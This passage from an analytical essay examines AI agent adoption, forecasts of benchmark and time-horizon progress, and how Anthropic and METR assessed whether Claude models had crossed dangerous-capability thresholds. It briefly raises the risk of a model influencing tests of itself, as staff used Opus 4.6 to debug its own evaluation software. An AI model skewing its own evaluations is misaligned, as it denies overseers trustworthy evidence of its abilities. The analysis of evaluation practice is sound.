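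Mollick acknowledges that he chose these projects, noticed what was wrong and asked for second versions. His examples therefore show what the models can do when an expert directs them, and most people don't use them that way.

### The case that something is missing

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that OpenAI talked of a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that it lacked clear product-market fit. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. Evans doubts that a better model would help people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may not know what to type into an empty box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

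Evans's figures cover chatbot use, so they are weak evidence about agents. His argument also differs from the claim that the models aren't good enough, since a capable model in an unsuitable product has plenty of unused ability. But in that case the company that designed the product is at fault, and telling customers to try harder won't fix the problem.

OpenAI partly agrees with Evans. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, its head of product, Fidji Simo, wrote that raw intelligence wouldn't be enough and that the company had to make it useful. She promised businesses reliable systems that understand their documents and procedures.

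Mollick has also moved some way towards this view. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) writes that executives keep telling him a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole struggle to benefit. He attributes much of this to AI companies building tools for one person at a time, so that a firm with 10,000 users has 10,000 private accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that he also questions why AI companies need consulting arms to help customers install their models if the models are good enough to destroy white-collar jobs.

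Checking an agent's work also takes effort, which can make the agent useless even when it usually succeeds. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford, asked Claude Code to update a paper on postal voting that he had published five years earlier. It collected new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Hall then hired a graduate student to check the work by hand, and the student found several errors, including missing data.

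Slow checking also raises the success rate an agent needs before it is worth using. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to draft a contract, or 90 minutes to brief an agent and check its draft, and has to write the contract herself if that draft is bad. The agent saves her time on average only if it succeeds in more than 75% of cases. She would be right to ignore one that succeeds in 70%, although that score on a benchmark would make it look able to do most of her job.

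### Practice or a new model?

Low use of agents could mean that the agents can't do more or that people haven't learned to get more from them. A better way to tell is to look at what changed when people began to get more out of agents. If they did so through practice while the model stayed the same, the ability was already there, but if they did so only when a new model came out, the earlier model probably lacked it.

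The test isn't perfect. In the lawyer's case, a rise in the success rate from 70% to 80% would make the agent worth using, so a small improvement in a model could cause a large jump in use. People may also try a new model just because it is in the news. Companies also keep changing their products between model releases, so use can grow even if users haven't practiced and the model hasn't improved.

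Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to applying this test. It measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that Anthropic would have expected if ability alone set the limit. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang".

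That is some evidence of unused ability, but only in a tiny minority of turns. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic was also improving Claude Code daily, which could produce a smooth rise too. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. According to a newsletter reproduced by MarketNews, the chart shows them lengthening again when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which would suggest that the agents themselves were the limit.

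Anthropic's second piece of evidence is weaker. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff had to intervene per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during that period, so the improvement may simply have come from a better model.

In the same study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

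It's less clear that practice caused the change. The data on permissions cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in mid-February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so they were not typical users and may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also asks for permission by default, and some users may just have taken a while to change the setting.

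A study of ordinary conversations with Claude controls better for differences between models. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same task, and about 4 when the study also adjusted for model, country and type of use. Experience seems to have a real but small benefit. The benefit may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because people who got poor results were more likely to have given up before six months, and Claude judged which conversations had succeeded.

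Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than time spent with the tool. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated how well users understood the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, on a five-point scale. An expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice's. Much of that difference came from experts doing different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions, down from 2.4 times before the adjustment.

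More expert users also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Some of this correlation may be circular, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, and a session that goes badly can make its user look like a novice.

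Even if the effect is real, it supports both explanations. Novices got less out of the agent than it could do, so some of its ability went unused. But the agent also needed instructions from someone who understood the problem, and a more capable agent would not. A human professional hired for the same job would supply much of that understanding.

### The same model in different workplaces

Differences between workplaces are much larger than those between new and experienced users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared how three groups of people divided their use between Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026:

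| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model could do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They all worked for OpenAI, as employees or contractors, and The Next Web points out in *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* that every number comes from the company that sells the product. The argument also holds only if the people being compared have similar jobs, but OpenAI has an unusual number of programmers.

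Lawyers make a fairer comparison. The average legal worker at OpenAI's customers produced only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex, while OpenAI says its own lawyers produced over 85% of theirs that way. In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of AI use by OpenAI's engineers, but the company's legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Its share of their AI use rose to about 20% by early April and to 75% within another month.

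Those lawyers had unlimited free use and colleagues who knew the technology well, and they still ignored Codex until 2026. This suggests that something really was missing. It may have been the product, since Codex began as a command-line tool and got a desktop app only in February. OpenAI also ran training sessions that spring and kept improving its tools. But its customers' lawyers could use the new app and the latest models too, and most of them still didn't. What they lacked was probably the training, the free use, the connections to company files or the encouragement from management. (Staff at the company that makes Codex may also feel some pressure to be seen using it.)

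People can use AI more without getting more done. The median legal employee at OpenAI produced 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but presumably didn't do 13 times as much legal work. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots for the same request, so switching from a chatbot to an agent inflates the count.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which compares the tenth of corporate customers that use the most tokens per person with those in the middle. The top tenth used 2.6 times as many tokens per person in January and 8.3 times as many in June, though both groups had access to the same models. OpenAI reselects the top tenth each month by tokens per person, so there will always be a gap. The rise probably shows that some firms moved to agents before others, but it doesn't measure how much the slower firms are missing.

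*Enterprise signals* also contains evidence that agents lack some abilities. It attributes their slower spread beyond programming to missing context and unclear standards, which also make jobs harder than tests. It predicts that better training methods will let models do more of this work, which implies that they could not do some of it before. Early results from METR, described by Anthropic, also suggest that newer Claude models save people considerably more time than older ones, based on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI.

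The evidence that people underuse agents' abilities is strongest in how much work they delegate. Lawyers at one firm use agents for nearly everything, while those at most other firms hardly use them, even though the same models are available to all. The evidence from results is much weaker, since long experience with Claude adds about 4 percentage points. A good part of the adoption gap also seems to come from a lack of products, company data and ways to check the work, which individual users can do little about.

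OpenAI or Anthropic could run a much better test by training a random half of its new business customers while keeping the model fixed, and separately switching a random group to a newer model without announcing it. The company would need to count the work each group finished and kept, since token counts would rise in either case.

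## How well have forecasts of agent performance held up?

Forecasts are another way to look for hidden ability. When agents keep beating forecasts, either the models improved faster than expected or earlier scores missed some of the models' existing ability. Most forecasters start from benchmark scores, so a score that understates a model's ability also distorts the forecast.

### Extending one benchmark

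The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to draw a curve through past scores and extend it. Forecasters usually choose an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. On this curve, steady progress means that the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount each year. If a score starts at 50% and its log-odds rise by 1 each year, it goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%, so the annual gain shrinks from 23 points to 3.

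Forecasters learn very little from benchmark scores near the maximum. If three tasks in a hundred are faulty, they can obscure a year of progress, and after that scores can't rise any further. Scores near zero are nearly as uninformative. If every model scores between 0% and 2%, nobody can tell when scores will begin to rise quickly.

### Joining easy and hard tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Their model is:

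score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The calculation uses only scores, not release dates or training compute.

Suppose four models have taken an easy test, a hard test or both. The scale needs a fixed point, so give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1:

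| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 4 |

The easy test gives the abilities of W, X and Y. X and Y also took the hard test, and their scores there fit a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. Two shared models are needed to find these two unknowns. Z's score of 73% on the hard test puts its ability at 4, one unit above the test's difficulty. Z is therefore four units better than W, although they never took the same test. On the easy test, Z would have scored about 98%, and a much better model would have scored almost the same.

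The link depends on the accuracy of the shared models' scores. Going from 50% to 51% on the easy test raises a model's estimated ability by 0.04 units, but going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. If X and Y had both scored near the ceiling of the easy test, small errors in their scores would have shifted the estimated difficulty of the hard test and the estimated ability of every model measured with it. Ho and colleagues suspect a similar problem with low scores, where their method may overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models do well on them.

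The study applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different numerical scale.

The index can summarise so many tests in one number because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that this may be because a general ability lies behind the scores, or because companies work on every field before each release. If the second explanation is right, the index is a worse guide to fields that companies neglect. Even among the tests it includes, Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which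 uses images.

Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible date for the test. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low, because companies were about to release "reasoning" models, trained to think at length before answering.

A harder check is now possible. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), using this conversion:

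time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 had an ability score of 2.65 in August 2025. Adding 0.55 a year gives about 3.34 in November 2026, which converts to a horizon of 38 hours, or 24 to 66 hours using the ends of the interval for the yearly gain. METR's November tests reportedly gave recent models a horizon of about a working week. The conversion is rough and METR had changed its tasks by then, but the linear forecast published in December 2025 was close to the reported result.

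### Predicting agents from cheaper tests

Testing an agent can cost thousands of dollars, so some researchers try to predict its score from tests that need only one answer from the model. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, started with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 such tests. For each of four agent benchmarks, they selected 100 questions on which models' results tracked their agent scores, then fitted a formula to convert one into the other. They had 14 models, and predicted each from the other 13:

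| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The forecasts cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. Their error is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, but they also rank models least accurately there. You'd expect this when models' scores are close together, because a guess near the average can't be far wrong but doesn't help you choose between two good models.

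Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 test visual understanding, even though the benchmark contains no pictures. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already answer the easier coding questions, so those questions didn't separate the models. But a new model that was good at programming and bad at visual puzzles would get a misleadingly low prediction. The researchers warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used to fit the formula.

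That is a serious limit for forecasting, because the interesting models are the ones that differ from their predecessors. All the agent scores also came from one harness, OpenHands, so PACE predicts what a model would score in OpenHands and can't show whether the model would do much better in another harness.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) deals with future models more directly, comparing six methods for predicting a model's score on an agent benchmark. Two predict the score straight from the model's release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. The best method used release date to predict the single number that explains most of the variation in models' scores, then used that number to predict the agent benchmark score. A version that instead used Elo ratings, which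 come from comparing models in pairs, was close behind.

### Who was wrong, and by how much

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

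Some of these errors are easiest to compare as time:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath at 32% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at 23% (Todd) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
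| AI solving an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks, but progress still came at least a year earlier than he predicted. He did better on the 80% time horizon, which in October seemed on track to reach his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

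He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much that second mistake can matter. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that progress in log-odds gives about 91% for September 2026, close to the 94% that models reached. But OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% within weeks of the 2% result, and starting from 24% gives only 55%. The method is sound, but its forecast depends on which of these two scores, recorded only weeks apart, you start from.

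"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how 421 people did in a survey about 2025. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were:

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
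| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the forecasters were about as uncertain as they should have been. They did much worse on revenue, where they expected $16 billion for three companies and the result was $30.4 billion.

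These respondents were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and they had mostly found the survey through an AI newsletter and posts on X. They also had to forecast only one year ahead. Many of Todd's misses may also share a cause. Anyone who expected progress to return to its pre-2024 pace would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons, so these errors aren't independent evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI.

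SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the group's forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held the score down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%, but OpenAI later found serious faults in a far larger share of the tasks. A model passed 88% in April 2026, so the forecast was only about four months early.

### Cotra's forecast of the time horizon

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, but her forecast for the following year was still too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains how she made that forecast in January 2026. The best measured time horizon at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40 hours.

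By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Based on that estimate, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If "about a working week" is right, her January forecast was too low by less than one doubling, or about three months of progress. Her March guess now looks too high, possibly by more than the January forecast was too low, though METR's new tasks make the comparison imprecise.

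Cotra also doubts that the horizon will mean much at such lengths, because few software tasks seem to be year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple browser game is slightly easier to divide. A month-long project often benefits from being split up, and a project that would take one person years nearly always has to be.

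If that's right, an agent that can consistently do 80-hour tasks may be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some copies of the agent would plan and assign the work, and others would do it. A horizon of 80 hours could then be almost as useful as one of 8,000, and a forecast of when agents will reach 8,000 would matter little.

This argument depends largely on the word "consistently". If an agent succeeds on half of its 80-hour tasks, it will complete ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. But if the managing agents can recognise a failed piece and assign it again, ten pieces will take about 20 attempts. Cotra thinks the scheme probably won't fully work, because people on a large project need some sense of the whole. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough to remove that need might take two months. She mentions a colleague's suggestion to measure instead the calendar time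 a large team would need.

### Did poor elicitation cause the misses?

Elicitation can distort a forecast in two ways. If all the past scores came from a weak harness, the forecast starts too low, and the first good harness looks like a jump in ability. If only the older scores came from one, the rise to the newer scores looks too steep, and the forecast may end up too high.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives a good example of the first. In February 2025 it forecast the SWE-bench Verified score for early 2026 as 55% with a simple harness and 85% with better elicitation. The actual best score was 80.9%. Someone who had seen only the lower forecast would have been shocked, even if the models had improved exactly as expected. (The forecast of 55% wasn't necessarily wrong, since it was about agents with less work behind them.)

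The survey's figure of 24% for o3 on FrontierMath has a related problem. It came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. Epoch AI's results settled the question at the end of the year, so the forecasters' starting figure and the final result came from different sets of tests.

You can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness only when two models have been run in the same harness, as they were on ARC-AGI-3. The headline scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ by 92 points. About 55 of those points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the change of harness accounts for the other 37. A better harness added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games, so the model accounts for most of the gap whichever change you count first.

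The gains from better elicitation also seem too small to explain Todd's largest miss, on FrontierMath. AISI's researchers found that using ten times as many tokens added about 12 points, but his forecast differed from the September score by 62 points. There is even less evidence that elicitation affects time horizons, since METR found no clear gain from commercial harnesses and little from a larger budget. Hacking may be different, because the larger budget made the trend there about 60% steeper.

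Ho and colleagues' data allow a rough limit on the average effect of better elicitation. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that it would still have risen by about 0.3 if training compute had stayed fixed. They call this 0.3 algorithmic progress, but their index doesn't record the harness or the budget, so the figure includes any improvement in elicitation over the years. Better elicitation could therefore explain at most about half of the trend, and probably much less, because the figure also includes better training methods. The estimate is weak, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

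Reasoning models make the split even harder to draw. Companies trained them differently from earlier models, and part of the benefit is that they use a large budget better. A forecaster who failed to predict them in 2024 was wrong about training, but a tester who allowed only short answers would have missed much of the improvement.

### Does a jump belong to the model or the scale?

A more basic objection is that no scale of AI ability has equal units. A model that scores 60% on a maths test is probably better at maths than one that scores 40%, but it isn't 50% better. Time horizons have the same problem. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 5 hours and Opus 4.6's was about 12, so if every hour were an equal unit of ability, one new version would have added more ability than all previous AI progress.

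Combined indices avoid that absurdity, but their units depend on the curve the researchers chose. With Ho and colleagues' curve, a rise from 98.2% to 99.75% on a test with a slope of 1 counts as two units of progress, the same as a rise from 50% to 88%. With the normal distribution, another common choice, the first rise would be about 60% as large as the second. Scores near the ceiling are too noisy to show which curve is right.

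Progress may also seem to speed up when only the mix of tests has changed. If researchers respond to reasoning models by writing many new reasoning tests, the index gives more weight to what the newest models do best. This could have happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues find that ability began to rise 1.95 times as fast that spring, and METR's time horizons began to grow faster at about the same time. If both sets of tests changed in the same direction, the agreement between these results is weaker evidence of a real speedup than it appears.

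Chance can also produce an apparent acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration has a prior probability of 50% and the method would detect one 90% of the time, an alarm raises that probability to only about 70%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

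Forecasts that gave a score and a date can still be checked despite this objection. Models passed 32% on FrontierMath at least a year before Todd expected, so that forecast was too slow regardless of how much capability a percentage point represents. The objection does weaken claims about how large a jump was or whether the pace of progress has doubled, which people often take as signs of an overhang.

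### A forecast that leans on company data

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and forecasts when AI will automate AI research, has gradually moved away from benchmarks. In April it still relied on time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called them the best single piece of evidence on the automation of coding. After seeing new results, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

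By August the group was less happy with this measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would do. They added forecasts that used revenue and, their favourite, "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level needed at 20:

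time left = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The resulting estimate is May 2028, but its weak point is the starting value for uplift. METR's trial suggested an uplift of at most 1.2, which would move the date to May 2029, though METR thought this figure too low. Anthropic's staff reported about 4, which would move it to the autumn of 2027. Progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

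In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

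The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Their simple extrapolations, based on inputs such as staff estimates of uplift and the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated, predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more elaborate model, restricted to scenarios that match that speed-up, gives a median arrival date of February 2027.

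Much of this evidence comes from inside a company, so benchmark saturation doesn't obscure it. But METR measured Anthropic's pace by benchmark results, and "twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if every unit of progress is the same size. Several of the extrapolations also start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources.

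Under the group's most aggressive model in August, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that the model was badly wrong. They could be right, but the low probability is also a reason to doubt the new estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it were 1.3 times, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24 times, and there would be much less reason to move the forecast.

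## What can replace a test that no longer sets an upper bound?

A company that underestimates a model's dangerous abilities and releases it may learn of the mistake only after someone has used the model to do harm. Leading developers therefore publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities and the protections each would require. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger ones.

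Anthropic used "rule-out" tests to show that its models lacked a dangerous ability. It expected any model with the ability to pass, so a failure was evidence of safety, though not proof, because a better harness might have let the model pass. The tests are easier than the real task, so a model can pass them without having the dangerous ability. Once models pass all the tests, Anthropic loses this evidence of safety and gains little evidence of danger.

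### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer gave useful evidence and planned to drop them.

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up would take an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold one about 40. The model's best result was 190-fold in the standard harness and 427-fold in an experimental one. By Anthropic's estimates, the change of harness raised the equivalent expert time from about 8 hours to more than 40. The company said the result suggested "some capability overhang".

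Because the tests were saturated, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better harnesses and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

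The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic doesn't describe any similar check on the 11 who said no, and checking only the unwelcome yeses can lower their number but not raise it. The follow-up also makes a big difference to the result. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, 5 yeses would put the true share of yeses anywhere from 11% to 59%, while 0 would put it below about 21%. Even a perfect survey would have measured opinions about the model rather than its ability.

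METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of the survey in a risk report that month, and criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that came after the release, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

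Anthropic called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". Although it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it published the sabotage risk report that its policy requires for models that have. It also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, which would be a problem if a model ever tried to influence its own results.

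### What the alternatives cost

The hours in the first and last rows of this table come from specific cases, and the other entries are rough estimates.

| Substitute | Cost | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 3,200 expert hours to time people on fifty 32-hour tasks | Months | Models may pass them soon after they are ready |
| Controlled studies of people using AI | Days of work per participant, plus expert marking | Weeks to months | Participants have less time than a determined group would |
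| Staff surveys | An hour or so per person | Days | Opinions can be wrong, and employees have a stake in the answer |
| Unsolved problems | Little to set, sometimes a lot to check | Days to months | Failure shows very little |
| Outside assessors with inside access | About 1,100 staff hours | 11 weeks | The company controls what they see and publish |

The figure for longer tasks assumes two people per task (2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours). At $150 an hour, their pay would come to $480,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks or replacing people who give up. If the tasks have to get longer as models improve, to stay ahead of a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, the same number of tasks will need about 22,000 hours a year later.

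Controlled studies can still set a useful limit after the automated tests have stopped doing so. Anthropic ran trials in which people used a model to write virology protocols, and experts counted the critical failures, meaning errors that would stop a protocol from working. The company would have found it hard to rule out the dangerous ability if the average had fallen to 1.8 failures or fewer:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
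|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 was a long way from the limit. But the results improve with the number of days, not with how recent the model is, so the extra time may explain the whole difference between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The trial gives decent evidence about what people can do with the model in three days, but a group trying to make a weapon could spend months, so a safety policy needs a different limit.

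Studies of people also become harder to run as AI improves, as METR found when developers stopped wanting to work without it.

Unsolved problems are better at revealing ability than at ruling it out. A model that fails to prove a theorem no human has proved may still be as good as the best human mathematicians. These problems are useful for comparing models if testers give every model the same new batch at once, before anyone publishes a solution. Each problem can be used only once, though, and most of the abilities that worry safety teams have little to do with open problems in mathematics.

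### METR inside Anthropic

The fullest trial of outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI doing the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The assessment took roughly 1,100 hours of work, a third of what it would take to time people on the fifty long tasks.

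METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, so this substitute for benchmarks still partly depends on them.

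Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and were much more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

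Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up, which is a serious reason, since a safety assessment that helped rivals go faster would defeat its own purpose. But the removal leaves the public with the index, which on its own is compatible with almost no acceleration.

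METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens, and it could disclose that redactions had affected its findings. But its independence had limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

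Inside access revealed information that Anthropic's public statements had obscured. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

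### A threshold at twice the old pace

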